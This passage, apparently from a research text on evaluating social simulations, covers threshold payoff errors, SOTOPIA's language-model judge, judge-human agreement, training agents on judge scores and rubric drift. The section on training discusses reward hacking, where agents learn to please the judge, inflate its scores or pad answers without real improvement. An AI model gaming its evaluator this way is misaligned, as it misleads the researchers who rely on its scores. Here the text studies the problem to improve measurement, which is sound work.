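The damage from a wrong answer depends on the payoff rule. Suppose Ana and Ben strike and the other three work. The strikers get nothing and the workers get 3 each, so the group total is 9. If the reading model mistakes Carla for a striker, the code counts three strikers and applies the payoffs for a successful strike. Ana, Ben and Carla then get 5 each, the other two get 8 each, and the total is 31.

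One wrong answer moves the group from the lowest total in the game to the highest. Carla's score rises by only 2, while the other four workers' scores rise by 5 each, although the model read all four correctly.

For comparison, take a version without a threshold, in which the employer pays all five workers 1 more for each person on strike:

$$u_i = 3(1-x_i)+\sum_j x_j$$

If everyone strikes, each worker still gets 5, as in the original game. With two true strikers the total is 19. Mistaking Carla for a striker lowers her score by 2 and raises each of the others by 1, so the total becomes 21. The error is the same size however many people are really on strike:

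| True number of strikers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in total, original strike game | −3 | −3 | +22 | −3 | −3 |
| Change in total, no threshold | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |

Each column shows the effect of the model mistaking one non-striker for a striker. The opposite mistake reverses the sign of the effect, so missing one of three true strikers lowers the original game's total from 31 to 9.

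Published payoff rules also differ in how much one misreading would change the group total. *CoopEval* has a three-player public goods game in which each contributor receives $1.5k/3$ and each non-contributor receives $1+1.5k/3$, where $k$ is the number of contributors. The group total is $3+0.5k$, so misreading one player's choice would always change it by 0.5. In the four-player Stag Hunt from *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, everyone gets 10 if all four hunt the stag. Otherwise, stag hunters get nothing and hare hunters get 3. If three players hunt the stag and one hunts a hare, misreading the hare hunter's choice would raise the total from 3, the lowest possible, to 40, the highest. Players in both studies choose from fixed lists of actions, so these errors would arise only if the games were run in free prose and a model read the results.

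Small error rates also compound in the Stag Hunt, because success depends on every player. If a reading model were right about each of the four players 95% of the time, with independent errors, it would recognise a successful hunt only about 81% of the time ($0.95^4 \approx 0.81$).

In games without a threshold, larger groups give some protection against misreadings. With $n$ players in identical positions, one misreading moves the total by $1/n$ of its range. A threshold removes this protection when the group is close to it. In the strike game, self-interested workers who coordinate well are likely to be close, because the only successful strike that is a Nash equilibrium has exactly three strikers, and overlooking one striker does the most harm at that number.

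A correct group total doesn't guarantee correct individual scores. If three workers strike and the model confuses one of them with a worker who stayed on the job, it still counts three strikers and reports the correct total of 31. But it gives the striker 8 instead of 5 and the other worker 5 instead of 8. A researcher comparing agents needs to check which workers the model counted as strikers, as well as how many.

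The model has to read the text most reliably when the payoff rule has a threshold, because one person's action can then change the result for everybody. Examples include strikes that need a minimum number of workers, close majority votes, and joint tasks that fail if any member fails. Occasional misreadings matter less when the rule adds up contributions, at least for group totals.

Knowing the threshold also helps a researcher choose which runs to check. In the strike game, a single misreading can change the total by 22 only if the model has counted two or three strikers, so a person should reread those runs first. If it's still unclear from the text what Carla did, the code can calculate both outcomes, and the researcher can report that the total is either 9 or 31.

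## Scores given by a language model that reads the transcript

A judge model scores the whole transcript, so the designer doesn't need a separate question for every possible outcome. A closed question such as "Did Eva strike today?" works because the designer knew beforehand that striking would matter. It's harder to write one for a scene in which two friends are camping in the cold with a single blanket. The friend who wants it might get half, give it up in exchange for a promise of breakfast, or win the argument but end the friendship.

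Much of the evidence about language-model judges comes from *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark built from scenes of this kind.

### An episode and its seven scores

Each episode of SOTOPIA combines a scenario, two characters and a private goal for each character. In one scenario, someone is selling an antique chair for $100. The buyer wants to get it for $80 and the seller wants to get $90. Each character has a profile with an occupation, personality, values and secrets. Friends, relatives and romantic partners can see everything in each other's profiles except the secrets, while strangers see nothing. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4 to draft 40 characters and 90 scenarios, corrected them by hand, and matched each scenario with five pairs of characters, making 450 tasks.

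On each turn, an agent speaks, gestures, takes a physical action, does nothing or leaves. An episode ends when an agent leaves or after 20 turns. GPT-4 then receives the episode, the characters' goals and written instructions for scoring seven dimensions. For each agent and dimension, it writes out its reasoning and returns a whole number. For goal completion, for example, it must restate the agent's goals and analyse how far the agent achieved them before choosing a number.

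| Dimension | Scale | What the judge assesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the agent achieved its private goal |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether it behaved naturally and in character |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether it learned anything new and important |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship and the agent's standing got better or worse |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | What it gained or lost |
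| Secrets | −10 to 0 | Whether it gave away something it wanted to hide |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether it broke moral rules or laws |

Secrets and social rules have no positive scores because Zhou and colleagues treat discretion and decent behaviour as a baseline.

*SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) defines the overall score as the plain average of the seven scores. The highest possible overall score is therefore 40/7, or about 5.7, and the lowest is about −4.3. GPT-4's overall score of 3.31 as an agent is well above the middle of that range, though it would look poor on a scale of 0 to 10.

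### Buying a bicycle from a neighbour

Some SOTOPIA scenarios are price negotiations, which a payoff rule could also score. The agents' instructions give each side a target price and mention a penalty for missing it by a lot and a bonus for beating it. This payoff rule doesn't specify the size of the penalty or bonus, and a judge model decides how well the agents did.

In an invented example, Omar wants to buy a used bicycle for his daughter from his neighbour Nora, and his target price is $70. The designer has also recorded privately that the bicycle is worth up to $100 to Omar and $60 to Nora. Nora asks for $110. Omar tells her that his daughter starts at a new school on Monday, and thanks her for looking after the girl last week. Nora warns him that the brakes are loose. "Then let's not haggle," he says. "Would ninety be fair?" Nora agrees, tightens the brakes and offers to show his daughter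 the way to school.

A common payoff rule for bargaining scores agents by surplus. Buyers get their private value minus the price, and sellers get the price minus their private value. Under this rule, Omar, the buyer, gets 10 and Nora, the seller, gets 30. A judge model with a rubric for goal and relationship might give Omar +4 for the relationship and 5 for his goal, because he got the bicycle but paid $20 over his target.

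In a second version, Omar calls the bicycle a wreck, invents a cheaper offer from another seller and pushes Nora down to $70. The judge might give him 10 for his goal and −2 for the relationship.

| | Friendly Omar | Hard-bargaining Omar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price | $90 | $70 |
| Omar's surplus | 10 | 30 |
| Nora's surplus | 30 | 10 |
| Omar's goal score | 5 | 10 |
| Omar's relationship score | +4 | −2 |
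| Average of Omar's two scores | 4.5 | 4 |

Omar's surplus is three times as large when he bargains hard, but his average score on the two judged dimensions is slightly higher when he's friendly. Since the judge's scores are invented, the example shows only that the two methods can disagree, not how often they do.

Both scores fit the transcript. Surplus measures Omar's share of the $40 gain from trade, which was smaller when he was friendly. The relationship score accounts for Nora's goodwill, which Omar may need the next time he wants someone to look after his daughter. A designer could include goodwill in the payoff rule by giving it a dollar value. If keeping Nora's goodwill is worth more than $20 to Omar, the friendly deal scores higher under the rule too.

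The methods also need different information, since a designer can't calculate the surplus without recording the private values, which aren't in the transcript. The relationship score is partly a forecast, because the episode ends before Omar asks Nora for another favour. The combined surplus is 40 at either price, so a researcher interested only in that total would find no difference between the versions.

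### Adding friendliness to goals

Omar's friendly manner made up for much of his shortfall on the goal because the average counts a point on every dimension equally. All seven SOTOPIA scales are ten points wide, but a dimension on which agents' scores differ widely affects the ranking more than one on which they all score about the same. In the original results, GPT-4's seven scores as an agent add up to 10.09 more than those of the weakest model, MPT-30b-chat. Goal completion accounts for 3.52 of this and believability for 3.11, while secrets and social rules together make almost no difference. An agent can therefore raise its total nearly as much by acting in character as by achieving its goal.

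*Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) provides a real case in which the average reverses a ranking. The researchers trained one agent on a judge's goal scores and another on its knowledge scores. On the benchmark's hard tasks, the agent trained on goals had the higher goal score (7.21 against 6.93), but the agent trained on knowledge had the higher overall score (3.61 against 3.49), mainly because it learned more from its partners. The differences are small, but a leaderboard that showed only the overall score would rank the agent trained on knowledge first, even though it was less successful at its goals.

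The different zero points cause confusion even without averaging. *AURA* (2026) applied the seven dimensions to 36 conversations from a 200-step simulation. It lists secrets among the weakest results, at −0.67, and believability among the strongest, at 9.0. But the best possible score for secrets is 0, so on a scale from 0 to 10 secrets would score 9.33, higher than believability. Researchers can avoid these problems by reporting each dimension separately, though they then have to say which one matters if they want a single ranking.

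### How closely judges agree with people

To test GPT-4 as a judge, Zhou and colleagues had two crowdworkers score each of 222 episodes using the same instructions. Two models played 180 of the episodes, and the other 42 included at least one person. The table gives the correlation between GPT-4's scores and the human average, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 means no linear relationship.

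| Dimension | When models played the characters | When people played the characters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal completion | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial and material benefits | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Social rules | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Secrets | 0.22 | – |

Zhou and colleagues concluded from these 2023 results that GPT-4 could, with some caution, stand in for human raters on some dimensions when models played the characters, but only on goal completion when people did. A more detailed rubric describing what each part of a scale meant didn't help. The correlation for goals stayed at 0.71, and the one for social rules fell from 0.33 to −0.59.

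The low correlations don't all mean that GPT-4 judged badly. The average score for secrets was close to 0, which suggests that agents seldom leaked any, and a correlation is unreliable when the scores hardly vary. The raters also disagreed, which limits how closely any judge can match the average of two raters' scores. On a measure where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.38 for goals and only 0.16 for relationships.

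It therefore helps to know how well one person's scores predict those of other people. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026), five doctoral students rated 54 conversations for consistency and collaborativeness, using the same instructions as the judge. The researchers correlated each student's scores with the average of the other four, which gives a human benchmark for the judge.

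More recent results vary with the task. In *Sentipolis* (2026), a social simulation whose agents have changing emotions, linguists and judge models rated the same material with the same rubric. Their agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.825 with all dimensions pooled and at most 0.732 on any single dimension. Pooling can raise the figure because some dimensions usually get higher scores than others, and a judge that reproduces this pattern will partly agree with the linguists even if it can't tell a good conversation from a bad one. On one dimension, the judge's scores also bunched at the top of the scale, which reduced agreement.

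*Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked judge models to compare two models' replies to the same social situation and choose the first, the second, "both good" or "both poor". Four judge models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, matched the expert label in 43–45% of 152 cases. Random guessing would match 25%, and a single human annotator matched 84%.

These figures suggest that a respectable correlation over a whole benchmark may come largely from the easy cases. A judge can recognise that a fluent negotiator did better than an agent that kept losing track of its character, and still be unreliable when choosing between two competent agents. The figures don't measure the accuracy of SOTOPIA scores, because the judges saw single replies and gave no numerical scores.

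### The right order at the wrong level

Yu and colleagues had both GPT-4o and people rate goal completion. For their best agent, GPT-4o's average was 7.81 and the human average was 5.89, yet the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.866. This is possible because correlation ignores the level of the scores. If $H_i$ is the human score for episode $i$ and the judge's score is

$$J_i = a + bH_i$$

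then the correlation is exactly 1 for any value of $a$ and any positive $b$. For example, people might give four episodes 3, 5, 6 and 8, while a judge gives them 5, 7, 8 and 10. The judge has the order right, and even the distances between the episodes, but its average is 7.5 instead of 5.5. If a score of 7 or more counts as a success, the judge reports three successes and the people only one.

A high correlation is therefore good evidence that a judge can pick out the better episodes, but it is no evidence that the judge's average of 7.81 matches the average people would give. A researcher needs human labels to check or correct the level of the scores.

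Judges also differ in how high they score. Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, had four judge models score SOTOPIA conversations. DeepSeek-3.1 gave one agent an average knowledge score of 3.04, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave it 7.21. The goal scores were closer together, between 5.51 and 6.41. Across the evaluation, the correlations between pairs of judges averaged between 0.58 and 0.68. Before comparing scores from two papers, readers should check that both used the same judge.

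### Why use a judge at all?

Many goals have no natural unit of measurement. In an example from Hwang and colleagues, one friend is struggling to pay the bills and the other wants to help. The first friend's goal is to keep some pride if the other offers money. A payoff rule could count the dollars that change hands, but the same $50 might be a success or a failure depending on how the second friend offers it.

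Agents also do things for which a payoff table has no entry, like the worker who gave half a day's pay to the strikers. In one of Zhou and colleagues' episodes, a friend on a road trip asked GPT-4's character to take a turn at driving, and the character suggested pulling over so that both could rest. In another, an agent playing a prisoner had to persuade a fellow inmate to confess, and began by revealing her own secret, that she had covered up for her brother. A rule that recorded only whether the other inmate confessed would not count this mistake, but the SOTOPIA rubric has a dimension for keeping secrets.

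Human raters could cover all this too, but they're slow and expensive. The SOTOPIA crowdworkers needed 10 to 15 minutes per episode. *Social Arena* reports spending $132,400 on recruiting and training annotators, who supplied 17,676 votes. By contrast, Hwang and colleagues paid roughly $100 for the GPT-5-mini judge in their main evaluation.

The argument from coverage is convincing where no sensible rule exists, but the pattern of agreement between the judge and the human raters weakens it. When models played the characters, GPT-4's scores were closest to the raters' on goals and money, and money is the dimension a rule can score most easily. The scores agreed less well on knowledge, secrets and social rules, where a researcher needs a judge more. Including secrets in the rubric ensures that the judge scores them, but not that it detects a leak.

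### Training agents on a judge's scores

Because a judge model can score any conversation, researchers also use it to train agents. In *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 100 new social tasks per round of training and collected ten conversations on each. GPT-4 then scored how well the agents had achieved their goals, and the researchers trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on the high-scoring conversations, first those between GPT-4 agents and then its own.

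On the hard tasks, GPT-4 as judge gave the trained model 5.71 for goal completion and a GPT-4 agent 5.89, so the small model appeared to have almost caught up. Human raters gave them 4.29 and 5.25, a gap about five times as large. Training still improved the model, since people also rated it well above the original Mistral-7B for believability, relationships and social rules.

How the training data was selected probably explains part of the difference. High-scoring conversations include some that went well and some that the judge overrated. A model trained on both learns to negotiate better, but also picks up whatever habits the judge overrates.

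Yu and colleagues made the training signal more detailed by scoring individual utterances. GPT-4o reads the finished episode and gives each utterance $a_t$ an attribution $\mathcal{A}$ between 0 and 1 for its contribution to the outcome. The reward is

$$r_t = G \cdot \mathcal{A}(a_t, \tau)$$

where $G$ is the judge's score for the episode $\tau$. An utterance with an attribution of 0.5 in an episode that scored 8 earns a reward of 4. The researchers do this for goals, relationships and knowledge, rescale each dimension to run from 0 to 1, and average the three. A reward model learns to predict the result from the conversation so far, and the agent then trains against the reward model. Reading the whole episode proved important. When GPT-4o saw only the conversation up to each utterance, the trained agent's goal score was 6.69 instead of 7.81.

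An agent trained in this way might learn to please the judge without getting any better at its task, which researchers call reward hacking. Yu and colleagues argue that this didn't happen, because the improvement held up with five different judges, with five different partners and with human raters. Their human ratings support a weaker conclusion:

| Agent | GPT-4o's goal score | Human goal score | Correlation |
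| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained with the SOTOPIA-π method | 6.84 | 5.41 | 0.674 |
| Trained on goal rewards only | 7.21 | 5.80 | 0.754 |
| Trained on all three rewards | 7.81 | 5.89 | 0.866 |

Human raters scored the final agent 0.48 points higher than the SOTOPIA-π agent, while GPT-4o scored it 0.97 points higher. Adding the relationship and knowledge rewards raised GPT-4o's score by 0.60 but the human score by only 0.09. The correlation between GPT-4o's scores and human scores was highest for the agent GPT-4o overrated most, so checking it would not have revealed the growing gap. Agreement among five judges doesn't show that their scores are accurate either, since they may all overrate the same things.

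Researchers nevertheless compare training methods by these scores. Yu and colleagues' agent scored 7.17 on the hard tasks with GPT-4o as its partner, and they cite a score of 7.50 for AMPO, a method whose agents reason at length before each utterance.

Hwang and colleagues used different judges for training and testing. Their agent first writes down what it and its partner may be thinking, and then what it will say. For each point in a conversation, the researchers generated several pairs of thoughts and utterances and simulated up to four more turns after each. A Gemini Flash model scored the outcomes, and they kept the pairs for which the two agents' goal scores averaged at least 9, or the best pair if none did. Scores of 10 for the agent and 6 for its partner average only 8, so the selection favours deals that suit both sides.

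GPT-5-mini then scored the trained agents. Habits that only Gemini overrates would do little to raise the final results, but habits that both judges overrate still could. Three people checked 25 of GPT-5-mini's evaluations and found its reasoning about goals valid in 84% of them. They did not check the scores, and a judge can describe a conversation correctly and still score it too high.

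## Rubric drift: when the standard changes while the behaviour does not

A judge that always scores too high by the same amount does little harm to a comparison, because the error cancels when one average is subtracted from another. But suppose a researcher scores a group of agents in March, works on them and scores them again in June. If the judge by then scores the same behaviour one point higher than it did in March, the researcher will report one point of improvement that the agents did not make.

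Rubric drift occurs when a judge's standard changes but the behaviour it scores does not. It has four main sources. A judge may interpret the same rubric wording differently in different scenarios. Its scores may shift with the length of a transcript, the order of the transcript's parts or the examples the judge has already seen. The provider may replace or update the model. The designers may revise their criteria after seeing what the agents do.

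Rubric drift is different from "judge drift", which *PromptOps* (2026) defines as a fixed judge's loss of agreement with human raters when the cases it scores change. For example, a judge that agreed with human raters on price negotiations might agree with them less once the simulation added strikes, even if nobody had changed the model or the rubric.

### Offset, slope and noise

The straight-line formula that relates a judge's scores to human ones can also describe drift, once it includes time and noise. The score that a judge gives episode $i$ at time $t$ is then

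$$J_{it} = a_t + b_t q_i + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where $q_i$ is the quality of the behaviour by the standard the researcher intended. The offset $a_t$ raises or lowers every score equally, and the slope $b_t$ sets how strongly scores respond to quality. The noise $\varepsilon_{it}$ differs each time the judge scores the episode and averages out to zero. In this formula, rubric drift is a change in $a$ or $b$. The table shows what such changes do to a weak and a strong episode, leaving out the noise.

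| Judge's standard | Weak episode ($q=4$) | Strong episode ($q=8$) | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original ($a=0$, $b=1$) | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Higher offset ($a=1$, $b=1$) | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Flatter slope ($a=4$, $b=0.5$) | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| No slope ($a=7$, $b=0$) | 7 | 7 | 0 |

If the offset rises, researchers can still compare agents they scored at the same time, but they can't compare those agents with ones they scored earlier. The weak episode now passes a fixed cut-off of 5. A flatter slope makes real differences look smaller and moves some scores more than others. In the third row, the weak episode gains two points and the strong one gains none. If the slope is zero, the judge still returns scores, but they contain no information about quality.

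Averaging reduces the noise in a judge's scores but not an offset shared by all of them. If the noise in a single score has a standard deviation of 1 and the errors are independent, the noise in an average of 100 scores has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the judge's offset has risen by 0.8, the average is 0.8 higher however many episodes the judge scores.

### Scoring the same text twice

A researcher can measure a judge's noise by giving it the same text several times with the same prompt and settings. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) tested three models this way, running each three times on summaries and chat answers, not social simulations. It measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Researchers commonly ask for at least 0.8.

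| Judge | Is the summary consistent with its source? | Which of two chat conversations is better? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller, distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict all three times on only 61.3% of conversation pairs. These were mid-sized models from 2024 and 2025, so the figures don't describe the best current judges, but they show how much repeatability can vary between judges and tasks.

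A researcher can remove most of the variation by making the model always pick its most probable answer. This makes a judge more repeatable but not more accurate. On the summaries, Qwen 3 was right 79.2% of the time with this setting, 79.4% on average in a single ordinary run, and 80.6% when Haldar and Hockenmaier took the majority verdict of three runs. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) also measures a judge's agreement with itself separately from its agreement with people.

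Averages are much steadier than single verdicts. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, had GPT-4o Mini score 200 items per task ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for the mean scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. These intervals are narrow enough to separate good models from bad ones, but about as wide as the typical gap between adjacent models in the ranking.

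Repeated testing can also make noise look like drift. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated the common practice of testing for a change in the judge after every new observation, at the usual 5% significance level. On chat answers, this raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed, because each test added another chance of a false positive.

### One rubric, several scenarios

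Suppose a judge uses a rubric to score whether an agent "behaved cooperatively". A buyer who asks for a lower price is behaving normally, while a friend who asks for more than half of the only blanket may seem selfish. A good judge should take the situation into account, but there is a problem when the situation changes the score in a way the designer wouldn't accept.

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) provides an example from outside social simulation. Claude Sonnet 5.5 applied ten yes-or-no checks to responses that human annotators had accepted as faithful to their source texts, and a response had to pass all ten. The judge passed 48.8% of the faithful summaries but only 33.8% of the faithful answers to questions. One check, which forbade conclusions beyond what the source directly supported, failed more than half of the answers by itself. Answering a question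 from several passages usually takes some small inferences, so the same wording set a harder standard for answers than for summaries. In a social simulation, a check that an agent "did not pressure its partner" could likewise set a harder standard for haggling than for small talk.

In that comparison, both the task and the texts differed. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) isolates the judge by keeping the answer identical and changing only whether the judge also sees material from other agents (the peer context). The ratings changed, but in opposite directions for different judges. Averaging several judges could therefore hide these shifts.

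Other judges were steadier. When *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) added irrelevant information to requests that had to be classified for safety, most judges' accuracy hardly changed. The type of score may explain the difference. According to *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), models that seem stable when they classify text as safe or unsafe become much less reliable when they must choose a level on a scale. Judges of social simulations usually have to score on such a scale.

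### Length, order and earlier examples

Agents that talk more produce longer transcripts, and a judge may mistake length for effort. *BabelJudge* (2026) tests for this by padding the record of an agent's actions with steps that add nothing and counting how often the judge prefers the longer version. The position of an event can matter too. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026), judges rated how similar two documents were after researchers altered a passage in one. The ratings depended on the alteration's position, the document's length and the surrounding text, and the pattern varied between models. If the same holds for transcripts, a broken promise could lower an agent's score more in one turn than in another.

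A language-model judge may also have favoured long answers in social simulation. In *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained agents for SOTOPIA with the AMPO method, using a language model's assessment of the agents' progress towards their goals as the reward. The agents began to write longer answers without any real improvement in strategy, so the researchers multiplied the reward by a factor between 0 and 1 that penalised answers above a target length. To confirm that the judge favoured long answers, they would have had to score a padded and an unpadded version of the same conversation.

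Misleading text placed beside an item can change the score a judge gives it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had judges score machine-learning research proposals, some accompanied by a note about defects in a different proposal. The note lowered scores for sound proposals by 0.95 points when an older Qwen model was the judge and by 0.30 when its successor was. A simulation could have the same problem if the judge's prompt still contained comments on a previous episode.

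Earlier scores may also influence a judge. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes a test that shows the judge a randomly drawn previous score, which contains no information about the text. Another condition tells the judge only that the text is a revision. Comparing the two helps separate the effect of the score from that of calling the text a revision, although the version with a score also adds an attempt number. The influence of examples can be useful if it is constant. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) shows the judge a scored example from the same category to steady its use of the scale. But if the example changes between two rounds of an experiment, the standard may change too.

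### Replacing the judge model

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that companies that offer models over the internet may update or retire them without notice. A researcher who runs the same prompt on the same transcripts can then get different scores.

Zhang and Yang measured such changes with 348 stored research proposals. They compared an older and a newer version from each of three model families, keeping the proposals and instructions fixed. The shifts in the table are in standard deviations of the scores.

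| Change of judge | Shift in the mean | Share of the top 30% that changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (possibly no change) | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

Some of this turnover was noise, which Zhang and Yang measured by having each version score the proposals twice. In all three families, the old and new versions' rankings differed more from each other than two rankings by either version did. Replacing the judge produced more turnover than rescoring with the same version, by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

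Gemma's average shift was small because large shifts in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of the proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third, roughly what a steeper slope would produce. Mistral's slope almost vanished. Its new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific justification for each. That version could still tell good code reviews from bad ones, so a judge that works in one domain may fail in another.

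No single correction to the offset and slope can undo all of the drift, because many proposals changed places in the ranking and a straight line with a positive slope preserves order. For Qwen and Gemma, the best straight line from old scores to new ones explained less than 8% of the variation in how far individual proposals moved. Such reordering can occur when a new judge weights the criteria differently, for example by giving more weight to politeness and less to whether the agent achieved its goal.

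Researchers also cannot assume that newer judges are stricter. GPT-5.5 was 0.73 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the proposals, but switching between two DeepSeek models made the scoring more lenient. On chat answers and summaries, Li found that replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised the mean on eight of nine criteria, by up to 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest increase would be about 0.7 points on a ten-point scale, with no improvement in the texts.

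Some evaluations are much less sensitive to the choice of judge. In *WorldBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that carry out tasks in several languages, three judge models agreed on 94.1% of the items and ranked the agents identically. Results from Asgari and colleagues suggest why. When three Claude models applied the same specific yes-or-no checks to security reports, their pass rates for correct reports differed by only a few percentage points. When they used a general scale from 1 to 5 and only a 5 counted as a pass, Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. With a general scale, the standard for a top score depends on the model. Much the same is true of SOTOPIA's numerical scales, so changing the judge model is probably riskier in SOTOPIA than in an evaluation that uses a list of narrow questions.

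### Designers who revise their criteria

People's standards change as well. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" after a study in which nine practitioners wrote checks for a program that picked out well-known names from tweets. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For instance, two participants first required every name on the program's list to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they accepted lists in which most were. One of the two also admitted marking outputs as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

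Shankar and colleagues argue that people need criteria to grade outputs, but also need to grade outputs to discover their criteria. On this view, revising a rubric is often an improvement. For example, a designer who finds agents forging messages should add a criterion for forgery. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the less favourable possibility that evaluators are fitting their criteria to the outputs in front of them. Either way, scores from before and after the revision aren't comparable unless the researcher rescores the old transcripts.

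A small revision to a judge's prompt can shift its scores substantially. Li gave the same Gemini model a stricter prompt, with instructions to reserve the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower mark when in doubt. Mean scores for summaries fell by 0.10 to 0.23 on the 0-to-1 scale, depending on the criterion, which was a bigger shift than changing the model produced.

Designers can also ask a language model to revise the rubric. Asgari and colleagues tried this with reports on security weaknesses in invented computer systems. Their hand-written checks passed 97% of the correct reports. After a model had repeatedly reviewed the checks for gaps and ambiguity, the revised checks passed 6%, because the model had added requirements that weren't part of the task, such as advice on fixing the weaknesses. A report had to pass every check, so the extra requirements compounded, as misreadings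 do in the Stag Hunt.

The model's revisions could also make a rubric more lenient. Another rubric had a check, derived from human-labelled examples, for real risks that a report left out. The model deleted that check as too vague, and the share of unanticipated omissions that the rubric caught fell from 100% to between 8% and 25%. The method in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) deliberately changes the rubric, adding criteria during training as new weaknesses appear, so the same score can reflect different standards early and late in training.

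### An apparent gain of 0.9

Suppose that a team improves its agents and their mean score rises from 6.2 to 7.1. The team has also kept some anchor transcripts, stored transcripts that the judge scores again at intervals. Their mean rises from 6.0 to 6.8. Nothing in these transcripts has changed, so apart from noise, the rise must come from the judge. If the shift is additive, meaning that only the offset changed, the agents' real gain is

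$$(7.1-6.2)-(6.8-6.0)=0.9-0.8=0.1$$

The team would have to attribute eight-ninths of the apparent progress to the judge. But it couldn't tell from the anchors' mean whether the slope had changed too. Suppose half the anchors originally scored 4 and the other half 8. Each row of the table shows a way their mean could have risen from 6.0 to 6.8.

| Change in the judge | Weak anchors now | Strong anchors now | Agents' 7.1 on the old scale | Real gain |
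| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offset only | 4.8 | 8.8 | 6.3 | 0.1 |
| Flatter slope (0.6) | 5.6 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 0.3 |
| Steeper slope (1.4) | 4.0 | 9.6 | 6.2 | 0.0 |

In the second row, the new score equals 3.2 plus 0.6 times the old one. A new score of 7.1 therefore corresponds to $(7.1-3.2)/0.6=6.5$ on the old scale. The team needs both weak and strong anchors to tell these cases apart.

The correction is also noisy. With 25 anchors whose individual score changes have a standard deviation of 1, the estimated shift of 0.8 has a margin of error of about 0.4, which is enough to make the sign of a 0.1 gain uncertain. The anchors' scores may also shift by a different amount from those of the agents' transcripts. When Zhang and Yang replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, scores shifted by 0.45 standard deviations on their anchors and 0.73 on the wider set of proposals.

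*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) reports a very similar case with human judges. In two rounds, usually a few weeks apart, 63 researchers rated AI-generated research ideas and one human-written idea that stayed the same. Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues adjusted the AI system to the first ratings. The AI ideas then scored 0.29 points higher out of ten, but the unchanged idea had risen by 0.44. After correcting for each participant's own change in scoring, the estimated gain for the AI ideas was −0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.45. The rise for the unchanged idea wasn't statistically significant either, so the study doesn't prove that standards had become more lenient, but it does undermine the claim that the AI system had improved.

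### Can a fixed rule drift?

Payoff rules have an advantage over judge models because they apply the same standard every time, but only while their code and inputs stay the same.

Designers edit payoff tables too. Suppose that strikes in the simulation almost always fail, and the designer decides that two strikers should be enough instead of three. The total for a group with exactly two strikers rises from 9 to 34, although the workers have done nothing different. In Shankar and colleagues' study, a few practitioners wanted to change or replace coded checks after seeing how they worked. Those were checks on text, so the study is only indirect evidence that designers would also edit payoff tables. A change to code is easy to find, though, and the researcher can undo it by rescoring the recorded choices.

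The standard is harder to keep fixed when a language model reads the actions. An updated model might count "I'm with you all the way" as a strike where the previous one didn't. Near the strike threshold, one changed answer can change everyone's score. The agreement among judges in Asgari and colleagues' experiment suggests that narrow yes-or-no questions limit this drift.

Updating the game master causes a different problem, because it can change what happens in the simulation rather than how the results are scored. For example, the new game master may let more strikes go ahead uninterrupted. The payoff rule would then correctly give higher totals to agents that hadn't improved. Rescoring anchor transcripts wouldn't reveal this, because they contain events the old game master wrote. The researcher would have to rerun the old agents with the new game master.

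## Leniency and inflated cooperation rates

A constant error in a judge's scores cancels when researchers compare two averages, but errors in yes-or-no verdicts on whether an agent cooperated don't fully cancel. A lenient judge inflates an agent's cooperation rate by marking uncooperative episodes as cooperative, so the agents that cooperate least have their rates inflated the most.

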